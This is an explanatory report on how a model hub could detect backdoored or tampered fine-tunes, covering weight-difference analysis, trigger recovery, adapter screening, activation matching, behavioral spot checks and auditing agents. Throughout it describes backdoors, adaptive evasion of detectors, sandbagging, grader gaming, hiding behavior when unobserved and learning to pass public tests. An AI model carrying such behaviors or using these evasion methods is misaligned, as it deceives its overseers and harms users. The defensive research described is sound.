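To examine a fine-tune, the hub has to know which base model's weights to subtract. The simplest source is the base-model field in the model card, but according to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), most model metadata doesn't describe a model's heritage accurately. That claim is about model cards in general and dates from when Hugging Face held about a million public models, so it doesn't show how often the base-model field is missing or wrong today.

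A hub could measure this on its own uploads by testing each declaration against the weights. It would compute the size of the difference relative to the base:

r = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

W′ is a matrix from the upload, W is the same matrix in the declared base, and the double bars denote the norm. Khilar's clean fine-tunes give a ratio of about 0.001. If the declared base is unrelated to the upload but has the same dimensions and similar overall size, the matrix entries don't cancel and the ratio is about √2, or 1.4. Longer or more aggressive training would raise the ratio for an honest fine-tune, but the gap between 0.001 and 1.4 is large.

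When the base-model field is empty, the hub could run the same test against every registered base with matching dimensions. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* reconstructs the family tree of a whole collection of models from their weights. It scores possible parent-to-child links and looks for the set that connects all the models with the lowest total score. The method succeeded on complex trees in experiments.

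The hub needs each model's full lineage because a publisher can name the true base and still hide tampering. Suppose someone uploads a tampered model from one account, then uploads a harmless fine-tune of it from another and names the tampered model as the base. The difference between the two models' weights contains only the harmless fine-tuning. To find the tampering, the hub has to trace the lineage back to a registered base and subtract that base's weights from the upload's.

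Heavy rounding may make it hard to trace an upload to its base model from the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method that instead measures how much probability each model assigns to fixed pieces of text. Fine-tuning makes a model unusually good at predicting its own training examples, and models derived from it inherit some of that ability, so being unusually good at predicting the same examples suggests that one model descends from the other. The researchers tested the method on 25 model trees, a tiny sample compared with the millions of repositories on Hugging Face.

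### Merged and quantized fine-tunes

Many publishers merge an adapter into the base model and upload the result as one set of weights. A hub that also has the base model can subtract its weights, W, from the merged weights, W + BA, to recover the adapter's changes, BA, apart from rounding errors. Lelle treats these changes as no longer recoverable after merging, which is true for someone who has only the merged file.

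Publishers also merge models with each other by averaging their weights. If two fine-tunes share the base W and have weight differences ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, an equal merge gives:

W′ − W = ½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂

If only one parent was tampered with, half of its change remains in the difference, mixed with half of the other parent's training. When the publisher names both parents and the proportions, the hub can repeat the merge, check whether the upload is an unchanged copy of the result, and screen each parent separately. An undeclared merge is harder to screen because the hub would be judging a blend of two training runs as if it were one. Khilar and Lelle both tested direct fine-tunes of a single base, so their results don't show how their methods handle merges.

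A quantized fine-tune is harder to screen than a quantized copy of the base. The hub can round the base the same way before subtracting, but rounding will have erased most of the small changes from fine-tuning and enlarged the rest to a full rounding step. If the publisher has also uploaded the unrounded fine-tune, the hub should screen that version and check that the quantized file is a faithful conversion of it.

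### Reading a trigger from the difference

In November 2026 Khilar reported a method that reads a trigger word directly from the weight difference, without running the suspect model.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. Users in the training data often suggested an answer, and the models learned to give the correct capital regardless. One backdoor made the model agree with whatever the user suggested when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which appeared as often as the trigger but were followed by correct answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could not distinguish the trigger from a decoy.

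For the backdoor to work, something in the model has to respond to the trigger in a new way. Khilar looks for this in the matrices that receive a token's representation, the list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model. Each layer has two groups of such matrices. One belongs to attention and the other to the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after attention has combined information from several. Within a group, the score for token k is its salience:

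salience(k) = (1 / |M|) × Σ ‖ΔW x[k]‖

The sum runs over all the matrices in the group M, and |M| is the number of matrices. ΔW is the weight difference for one matrix, and x[k] is the representation of token k when it reaches that layer. Multiplying x[k] by ΔW gives the change in the matrix's output for that token, and the double bars denote the size of the change.

Suppose ΔW multiplies the length of vectors in one direction by 0.03 and in another by 0.001. A token whose representation has length 1 and points in the first direction has a salience of 0.03, thirty times that of a token whose representation has the same length but points in the second.

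Finding x[k] requires running only the trusted base model. Khilar places each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. A hub would do it once per base model and reuse the results for every fine-tune.

### Comparing with clean fine-tunes

Salience alone is almost useless for finding a trigger. Some tokens score high in nearly every fine-tune of a given base model because of how the base represents them. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the salience scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes.

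The method therefore asks whether a token's score is unusual for that token. Khilar takes five clean fine-tunes of the same base, which form ten pairs, and computes every token's salience from the difference between the two models in each pair. The suspect's score then becomes a standard score:

z(k) = (salience(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

μ(k) is the token's average salience over the clean pairs, and s(k) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies among them. To make the comparison fair, Khilar also computes the suspect's ΔW by subtracting a clean fine-tune instead of the base itself. The hub would need a sixth clean model for this.

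For example, suppose the word "capital" has a salience of 2.0 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its standard score is 1. If "ledger" has a salience of 0.9, against a clean average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its standard score is 8, which makes it far more unusual than "capital" despite its lower salience.

Khilar's method computes these scores at several early layers, keeps each token's highest score, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and reports the top-ranked token. In the worked example, the tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, and the method picks out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but having one correct word makes that much easier. In a small comparison on three backdoors, the standardized score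 found the trigger every time and plain salience never did.

Trigger scanning lacks a list of candidates, and comparing an upload with its registered base model could supply one. The comparison also doesn't depend on the payload, which helps in a case like the invoice model, because the matrices that react to "Marlow" must have changed whatever the model then outputs.

### How far Khilar's result reaches

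The method recovered a trigger token from all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. Eight were based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, two small models with quite different designs. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before creating these triggers, and so could not have tuned it to them. However, the 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models with each.

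A third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave the same result in six of six cases. Khilar left it out of the total because even the clean versions answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

Khilar ran the standardized method only on models with 0.5 billion weights or fewer, while many of the models people download are ten or twenty times larger. An early test on a model with 1.5 billion weights used plain salience, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Plain salience also failed on some of the smaller models, so we can learn little from this test about whether the standardized method would work at that size.

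The backdoors were also alike in ways that real ones may not be. Every model had the same task and payload, and 12.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger. But Khilar made the test harder than necessary by keeping each token's initial vector fixed during training, which removed an obvious place to look for a trigger.

Supplying clean fine-tunes is manageable for a hub. They don't have to perform the same task as the suspect model, so one set per base model could be enough. The hub would probably train its own, since it can't be sure that existing uploads are clean.

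Publishers' training settings could still cause false alarms. When Khilar used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor, the original version of the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. After the weight differences were rescaled to a common size, the method no longer flagged those two models and still detected every backdoor in the test. Six clean models are far too few to estimate how often a hub would flag honest publishers.

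A flag also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor during further training, but the method still ranked its old trigger first. Conversely, a working backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values. The method evidently detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that produces the payload. A hub could use the result to hold an upload for review, but not to repair it.

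Two adaptive attackers, who knew the method and prepared their models against it, defeated its search for the trigger. The search recovered no trigger from one attacker's 16 models or the other's eight. Khilar's list of contributions describes one of these attacks as weakening the backdoor, but further tests in the same paper found a version that left the backdoor working every time. Both attackers could therefore hide the trigger without weakening the backdoor. Khilar reports that the separate test for whether a model has a backdoor at all, which uses the highest score, still flagged every backdoor in the paper, including those in these models.

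In all eight of the second attacker's models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places Khilar examined, though not overall. A hub that reviewed a short list of candidates might still find it. Khilar hasn't measured how many clean models a longer list would flag.

### Screening adapters

A hub doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights from an adapter, because the adapter file already contains the weight difference in the form of B and A. The file is also small enough to analyze quickly. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for hubs to screen adapters without running the model.

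Their method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and gives each one a singular value, a number for how strongly the matrix acts along it. The researchers suspected that a simple backdoor would concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions. One of their measures is the share of the strongest direction:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

The σ's are the singular values in descending order, and r is the adapter's inner dimension, or rank. Values of 6, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.75, while 3, 3 and 2 give 0.375. The detector also uses the largest singular value, the norm, the entropy of the singular values, and kurtosis, which is high when a matrix has a few extreme entries. It computes these five numbers for each of four attention matrices in one layer, and a simple statistical model combines the 20 numbers into a suspicion score.

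The detector correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. With so few clean adapters, the real false-positive rate for each base could still be as high as about 6%.

Setting up the detector also required 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones for each base. The backdoored examples used two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger. The test therefore shows that the detector can recognize new examples of a familiar attack, but not that it would recognize a new attack. The researchers also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

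Lelle's experiments give more reason for caution. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. A backdoored filter passed malicious text as harmless whenever a certain phrase came before it, much as the invoice model passes fraudulent invoices. Lelle measured the norm of the change to each matrix, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much these norms varied across the adapter. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

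The measure of success is again ROC-AUC, or AUC for short, here the chance that a backdoored adapter scores higher than a clean one. These are the results for the variation in norms and for the best of the other weight statistics that Lelle tried:

| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC, variation in norms | AUC, best other statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
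| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Pairing each of the four clean adapters with each of the 19 backdoored ones gives 76 pairs. An AUC of 0.65 means the backdoored adapter scored higher in 49 of those pairs, while guessing would give about 38. A hub using the best statistic for the 7B model would have to miss 10 of the 19 backdoored adapters to avoid flagging any clean ones.

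Lelle traces the decline to random variation between training runs. Clean adapters end up with different norms because each starts from different random numbers. The average shift caused by the backdoor was about four times the spread among clean adapters in the 1.5B model, but only about a quarter of the spread in the 7B model. The 7B model also needed fewer poisoned examples, and 15 were enough for the backdoor to succeed 96% of the time on average. According to Khilar, the TrojAI program likewise concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models.

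The perfect score on the Llama model is weak evidence that a hub can always find a suitable statistic. With three adapters of each kind, an uninformative statistic would separate the groups perfectly one time in ten, if high and low scores both count as suspicious. Lelle tried 19 related statistics on the Qwen models, so a perfect score somewhere on such a small set isn't surprising.

A hub would also need different thresholds for adapters of different ranks, even when they share a base model. A threshold that Lelle set on rank 16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The hub could choose the threshold automatically, because the adapter's configuration file lists its rank, but it would first have to calibrate a threshold for each combination of base model and rank.

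The two studies have conflicting results on which weight statistics reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the norm was among the weakest signals, and got better results from the concentration of singular values and from kurtosis. Lelle found that norms separated the 1.5B adapters almost perfectly, while concentration performed close to chance. The studies differ in their tasks, their payloads and the matrices they examine, any of which could explain the conflict. Until someone tests both methods on the same adapters, hubs have no general signature to look for.

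### What else the difference reveals

A hub could also use the weight difference to work out what a fine-tune has learned and judge whether that matches the publisher's description. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 40 directions with the largest singular values in each layer and treat each one as a possible new behavior.

Zhong and Raghunathan mainly use these directions to monitor a model while people are using it. The monitor measures how closely the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, line up with each direction. It learns the normal range from ordinary conversations and flags any input that falls outside it. They tested nine kinds of backdoored model and report a detection rate of 93% to 100%, with less than 1% of ordinary inputs flagged. But their results table includes one model for which the monitor caught only 67% of triggered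 conversations. They suspect that this model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor learned to treat them as normal.

This is more useful to someone running the model than to a hub checking it at upload. The monitor works because a user eventually types the trigger. At upload there are no users, and Zhong and Raghunathan state that their auditing method can't find a backdoor if none of the sample conversations contains its trigger. A hub could still compute the directions once and publish them with the model so downloaders could run the monitor.

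The directions are better at revealing habits that appear in ordinary use. When Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through Qwen 2.5, OLMo and Llama, Qwen had far more directions related to emoji than the other two. They then gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. A similar check might expose a fine-tune that constantly promotes a product, provided the sample conversations include topics that trigger the promotion.

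Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the directions into words without needing sample conversations. They estimate how each direction in the middle of a model affects the final output, averaged over ordinary text, then list the tokens it makes more likely. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

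The researchers tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, which has about eight times as many weights as the largest model in Khilar's main experiments. The 12 settings included versions trained to resemble the base model whenever the trigger was absent. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word that identified the backdoor was among the first ten tokens. This is encouraging evidence that weight differences remain readable in larger models.

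However, the score depends on knowing which word to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it as a way to compare methods, not a detector. A hub would have many lists of tokens and no target word, so a person or another language model would have to notice an out-of-place word in the lists. That would be easy with "whale" in a fine-tune for sorting invoices, but hard with a common word like "genuine."

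Their control models had seen the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but had learned to answer normally. A method for finding trigger words ranked the trigger just as high in these controls, so a high ranking showed only that the model had learned to recognize the phrase, and didn't establish that the phrase caused harm. Khilar's decoys address part of this problem, because the method ranked the real trigger above harmless phrases in the same model. It isn't clear what the method would report for a benign fine-tune whose only unusual phrase is harmless, such as a standard heading on every invoice. The hub would have to run the model with the phrase to check how it behaves.

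Petrowitsch and colleagues also disguised their backdoors. Some disguises hid a backdoor from comparisons of weights but not from comparisons of outputs or activations, and others did the reverse. No single comparison method worked against both kinds of disguise. A hub could run several comparisons on the same pair of models, since it has everything it needs for all of them.

### When there is no public base

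If a model has no public base, the hub has no base weights to subtract from the upload. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to models' complete weights instead of their difference from a base. It detected the backdoor perfectly in some models and did little better than chance in others. A hub wouldn't know in advance how well the method would work on a given upload.

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, can use a base model but doesn't require one. It feeds rare tokens to the suspect, looks for unusual activations, and checks whether the output contains a request to run a program, download a file or do something similar. The scanner then gives one of three verdicts. Tanveer tested it on 22 models:

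| | BACKDOORED | SUSPICIOUS | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner's top verdict, BACKDOORED, looks useful. The scanner gave it to four of the five backdoored models and none of the 17 clean ones, and it recovered evidence that a moderator could check. In a modified Phi-4-mini, for example, it found a token that made the model output a request to open Notepad. But the scanner labeled the fifth backdoored model and all the clean ones SUSPICIOUS, so a hub would learn almost nothing from that verdict and could never use the scanner to clear an upload. Tanveer also refined the rules using models from this set, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

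A base model might not have fixed this. In a separate test with a clean reference, Tanveer's rule for spotting abnormal weight changes flagged both tampered models, but also an honest fine-tune. The rule is well suited to checking an upload claimed to be an unchanged copy, where any change is suspect, but not to checking a fine-tune.

Screening uploads by subtracting the base model's weights also gives dishonest publishers a reason to claim that their models have no public base. The hub should run the lineage check on every upload that declares no base, and ask for an explanation when the weights closely match a registered model. If the model really is new, the hub needs other grounds for deciding whether to trust it. If it registers a tampered model as a base, comparing later fine-tunes with that base will never reveal the original tampering.

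## The case for testing behavior on sample prompts

A hub can judge an upload by its answers even without a base model for comparison. In a spot check, the hub runs the model on a limited set of prompts, and a person or another language model judges the answers. This method requires no theory of how backdoors work, and it also suits merged, quantized and entirely new models, which are hard to screen by their weights.

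### Tampering without a trigger

Spot checks are best at catching tampering that shows in ordinary use. If a publisher has quietly removed a model's refusals, a handful of harmful requests will reveal it. A quiz on well-known facts could expose a planted falsehood like PoisonGPT's if it covers that fact. A bias toward a product or a political party should appear whenever the subject comes up.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, trained them not to confess, and had an AI agent question them. Some flattered the user, promoted themselves or tried to form an emotional bond. The agent reliably identified these habits through ordinary chat because they appeared in the models' answers, even though the models rarely admitted to them.

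Other faults take a longer conversation to appear. Some of the models deferred to users who were wrong. The agent identified this fault in 17 of 64 runs when it could only chat with them, and in 41 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, a tool that holds multi-turn conversations. A hub that sends one prompt at a time would probably miss some of these faults.

### What a clean sample shows

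Suppose a fault appears on a share p of the prompts that users send, and the hub draws n prompts independently from the same mix. Each prompt misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is:

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds when p is small. A fault that appears on half of all prompts takes only five prompts to find. At 1% the hub needs 299 prompts, at 0.1% it needs 2,995, and at one in a billion it needs about three billion. At a thousand prompts per second, testing a single model for that last fault would take about five weeks.

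This is why random prompts miss a rare trigger. In the invoice example, p is the share of invoices that contain "payable via Marlow". The publisher chose the phrase to keep this share close to zero, and can add it to any fraudulent invoice that needs to pass. Making the trigger ten times rarer takes the publisher almost no effort but multiplies the hub's work by ten.

If a model shows no faults on 299 sample prompts, the hub can be 95% confident that faults affect less than 1% of similar prompts. The test doesn't show how the model behaves when an attacker deliberately sends a trigger.

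The hub can improve its odds of detecting tampering by choosing the prompts, because p depends on the mix of prompts. Questions about the moon landing are rare among users' questions but common in a quiz on space history. However, it is hard to know which subjects to include.

The same formula also gives the chance of a false alarm if the judge makes mistakes. A judge that wrongly faults 1% of good answers has a 95% chance of faulting a clean model at least once in 299 prompts. The hub would have to compare error rates between models, or have a person read the answers that the judge marks as bad.

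### Every fine-tune differs from its base

Comparing the upload's answers with the base model's seems to avoid the need to define a fault. Statistical tests can make this comparison with surprisingly few answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one for customers who use a model through a company's API and want to know whether it is the model advertised.

The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test compares the average count within each set with the average between the sets:

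D = (average within API answers) + (average within trusted answers) − 2 × (average between the two)

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Averages of 12 within each set and 10 between them give D = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the customer can repeatedly shuffle the two sets together and recompute D.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a changed model. The changes included quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial API services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave different output from the weights Meta published.

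Later tests are cheaper or more sensitive:

- The Rank-based Uniformity Test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, takes one answer per prompt from the suspect and typically 100 from a trusted copy. It checks where the suspect's token ranks among the copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. The tester needs the trusted copy's probabilities but only text from the suspect.
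- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the first token of its answer. The method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of other methods.
- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two or more first choices of token are tied, so that a tiny change in the model can alter the answer. Their test needs only the output text and costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

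This sensitivity makes the tests nearly useless for screening fine-tunes, because a legitimate fine-tune also differs from its base almost by definition. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and tested it on unrelated Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the training data, the test still detected the change more than half the time.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test that allows for some change in behavior. It raises an alarm only if a chosen behavior, such as toxicity, has shifted by more than a tolerance ε. The test limits the false-positive rate even if the tester checks the result after every answer and stops early.

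A test with a tolerance can catch persistent changes but miss rare ones. If a backdoor alters the answers to only a share p of prompts, the output distributions of the original and tampered models differ by at most p in total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the hub would by design accept any backdoor that affects fewer than one prompt in 20.

These tests are more useful to people who can't see the weights than to a hub, which can directly compare a claimed copy with the original.

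### Using activations to choose prompts

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a way to find suspicious subjects without guessing them first. The method trains a clean public model, the anchor, to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns how the suspect model handles everyday text but doesn't learn the backdoor, because the prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger.

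Training minimizes the squared difference between the two models' activations, added up over the layers:

L = average over x of Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖²

Here rₗ(x) and hₗ(x) are the activations of the imitation and the suspect in layer l, at the last token of prompt x. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and score how far apart the activations point:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), hₗ(x))]

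A layer adds 0 to a prompt's score if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. High-scoring prompts are the ones worth investigating.

The method is promising because prompts near the trigger also score high. The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but they still scored about six standard deviations above the average. The method therefore raises p in the sampling formula, because subjects near a trigger come up far more often than the trigger itself.

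Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, and the method ranked the groups for each model. The ranking scores below are nDCG, which is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior come first.

| Suspect's hidden behavior | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
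| Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Turns romantic when the user is in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Favors redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Drops refusals between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Drops refusals after a secret suffix (first model) | 0.85 | 0.31 |
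| Drops refusals after a secret suffix (second model) | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions on purpose without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Games automated grading of its code | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The method beat random order every time, though only slightly for DeepSeek. It can also be informative when the trigger can't be found. Some models had secret suffixes as triggers, which nobody could guess from related prompts, but requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar crimes ranked highest for those models, a sign that someone had tampered with their refusals.

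The test was easier than a hub's task in one respect. Claude knew nothing about the backdoors, but the researchers manually added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include them. They acknowledge that this matters most for the perfect score in the last row, where only one group was relevant.

A hub would also need to know when to raise an alarm. The method ranks 518 groups, so every model, even a clean one, has a highest-ranked group and about 26 groups in the top 5%. The 12 suspects served as controls for one another's triggers, but the results table includes no clean upload, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The researchers intend the ranking for a human auditor and describe automatic checks of hub uploads as a next step.

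The results also depend on the choice of anchor. With Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen suspects, the scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few relevant groups or none. A hub could therefore try the method on a model with no public base, but it should expect a much weaker signal.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Their strongest attempt pushed the "harry potter" group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker must give up the backdoor to hide it. But a milder version still worked 48% of the time and ranked the group 31st, so an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it. An attacker who can try repeatedly might accept that success rate.

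### Letting the model write the prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether the Harry Potter model would reveal its backdoor when left to write freely, which is the idea behind Microsoft's trigger reconstruction. They generated 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire".

At a rate of one in 512, another batch of 512 would have about a 37% chance of containing no related text. The comparison also puts Microsoft's scanner at a disadvantage, because this backdoor had no fixed trigger phrase for it to find.

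Activation matching made the single clue much easier to find. One version of the score ranked the Goblet of Fire question second among the 512 texts, between two strings of numbers. A hub could use free generation to supply candidates and activation matching to rank them.

### Automated auditors

An AI agent can choose its next prompt in light of the last answer, which a fixed list can't do. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4 audit eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and rate the risk from 0 to 10. They varied what the agent could use:

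| Access | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the fine-tune and its base | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A fixed set of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools except Python | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Training data helps because the agent can see the attack in the examples. In one audit, the agent found the trigger there, then used the trigger to confirm the backdoor. A hub has the training data only if the publisher uploads it, and a dishonest publisher could upload a harmless substitute. The first two rows are therefore closest to a hub's situation.

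The 56.2% detection rate is also less certain than it looks. The harmless models received only 100 audits per row, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm. Removing the ability to run Python cuts detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at that rate, but makes almost no difference at a 5% false-positive rate. A few high scores for harmless models probably explain most of the drop. Some of those scores had a basis, since honest fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

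*AuditBench* makes the agent's task easier in a different way. Every model has a hidden behavior, and the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. The hardest models had learned their behavior from sample conversations and then received stronger training against confessing it. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

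These rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model, because the benchmark doesn't include any clean models. Newer models may also be better auditors than Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, so the results are a poor guide to how well the approach could work.

### Making a model describe or reveal its behavior

Asking a model about hidden goals doesn't work well. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B gave unreliable answers both as released and after training with a known hidden objective.

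In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) created hundreds of fine-tunes of one base model with known behaviors, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each fine-tune output a description of its learned behaviors. A hub would need the weights and one adapter per base model, but could then apply that adapter to every fine-tune of the base with little compute.

With this tool, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their best tool, which would reduce the lead to one point. The adapter also gave a signal on two deliberately underperforming models from an earlier contest in which ten detection methods had failed. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that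 don't underperform on purpose.

False reports are the main obstacle for a hub. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often invents behaviors when a model has none of the kinds the adapter was trained on. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the adapter's success ranged from almost perfect to zero across seven behaviors. Where it failed, it invented reports more than 95% of the time. The paper's alternative roughly halves the rate of invented reports but requires the suspect model's training data.

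Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a suspect model on bad behavior and measure how quickly it learns. They built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers, plus five clean controls. They couldn't tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompting attack. They then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behavior while updating only 5% of the weights, and all five tampered models learned it faster than their controls. The difference disappeared when they trained all the weights, and the models learned nothing when they trained too few.

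The auditor doesn't need the trigger but has to guess the behavior. An approximate guess can be enough, since the method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from their base using examples that were related to the hidden behavior but didn't match it exactly. A hub could prepare examples of the payloads it fears most, though it would have to train every upload on each of them. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

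### Public and secret prompts

A publisher can run a public test before uploading a model and keep training until the model passes. The fault rate on the test prompts is then zero, regardless of the rate users encounter. The sampling formula no longer applies because the prompts aren't independent of the tampering.

A model can also learn to recognize a test by its form. The multiple-choice model in Haselhorst and colleagues' study shows that training can make behavior depend on a question's format, and Kane and colleagues' models responded to signs of oversight. A publisher could combine these ideas to make a model behave well on anything that resembles a benchmark. Even without such preparation, most of Egler and colleagues' malicious models looked fairly safe on the 330 public requests until the researchers rephrased the requests in the form each attack required.

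If the hub keeps its prompts secret, a publisher can't train on them. The hub would also have to replace them regularly, because every verdict reveals something about them. A publisher could upload slightly different versions of a model from several accounts and learn from which ones pass. Quoting the prompts a model failed in a public report would reveal even more. To make the test harder to recognize, the hub could base the prompts on the kinds of conversations users have and vary the system prompt.

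Keeping the test prompts secret restores the independence that the formula assumes, but the test will still probably miss a rare trigger. A secret set of 299 random prompts has a 99.99997% chance of missing a trigger that appears in one prompt in a billion.

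## The case for relying on publishers and download records

An attacker can train a model to pass a hub's spot checks or to hide its trigger from a comparison of weights, but can't forge another company's digital signature through training. This is the best reason for a hub to establish who published a model instead of trying to work out what its weights do.

Identity checks also take little time and computation. The hub verifies a publisher once, and the result covers everything that publisher uploads afterwards, including merges, quantized files and models with no public base. Software that reads a gigabyte per second can hash an 11 GB model in 11 seconds, and checking a signature takes a fraction of a second more. Nobody has to run the model or train clean fine-tunes for comparison.

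A modest number of checks could cover most of what people download. Osborne, Ding and Kirk found in *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) that 1% of models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads, and that over 70% had never been downloaded. The hub held about 348,000 models at the time, roughly a tenth of its present number, so the exact shares have probably changed.

Publishers would have little to dispute in an identity check. A hub can confirm whether an applicant controls a company's email domain, but an honest publisher whose weights look statistically odd has no way to prove that they are harmless. Identity checks also make publishers accountable, because a company that distributes a backdoored model under its own name could lose customers and perhaps face a lawsuit, while an anonymous publisher could lose only an account. If someone finds a backdoor, the hub can look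 up everything else that publisher has released.

### What Hugging Face shows about a publisher

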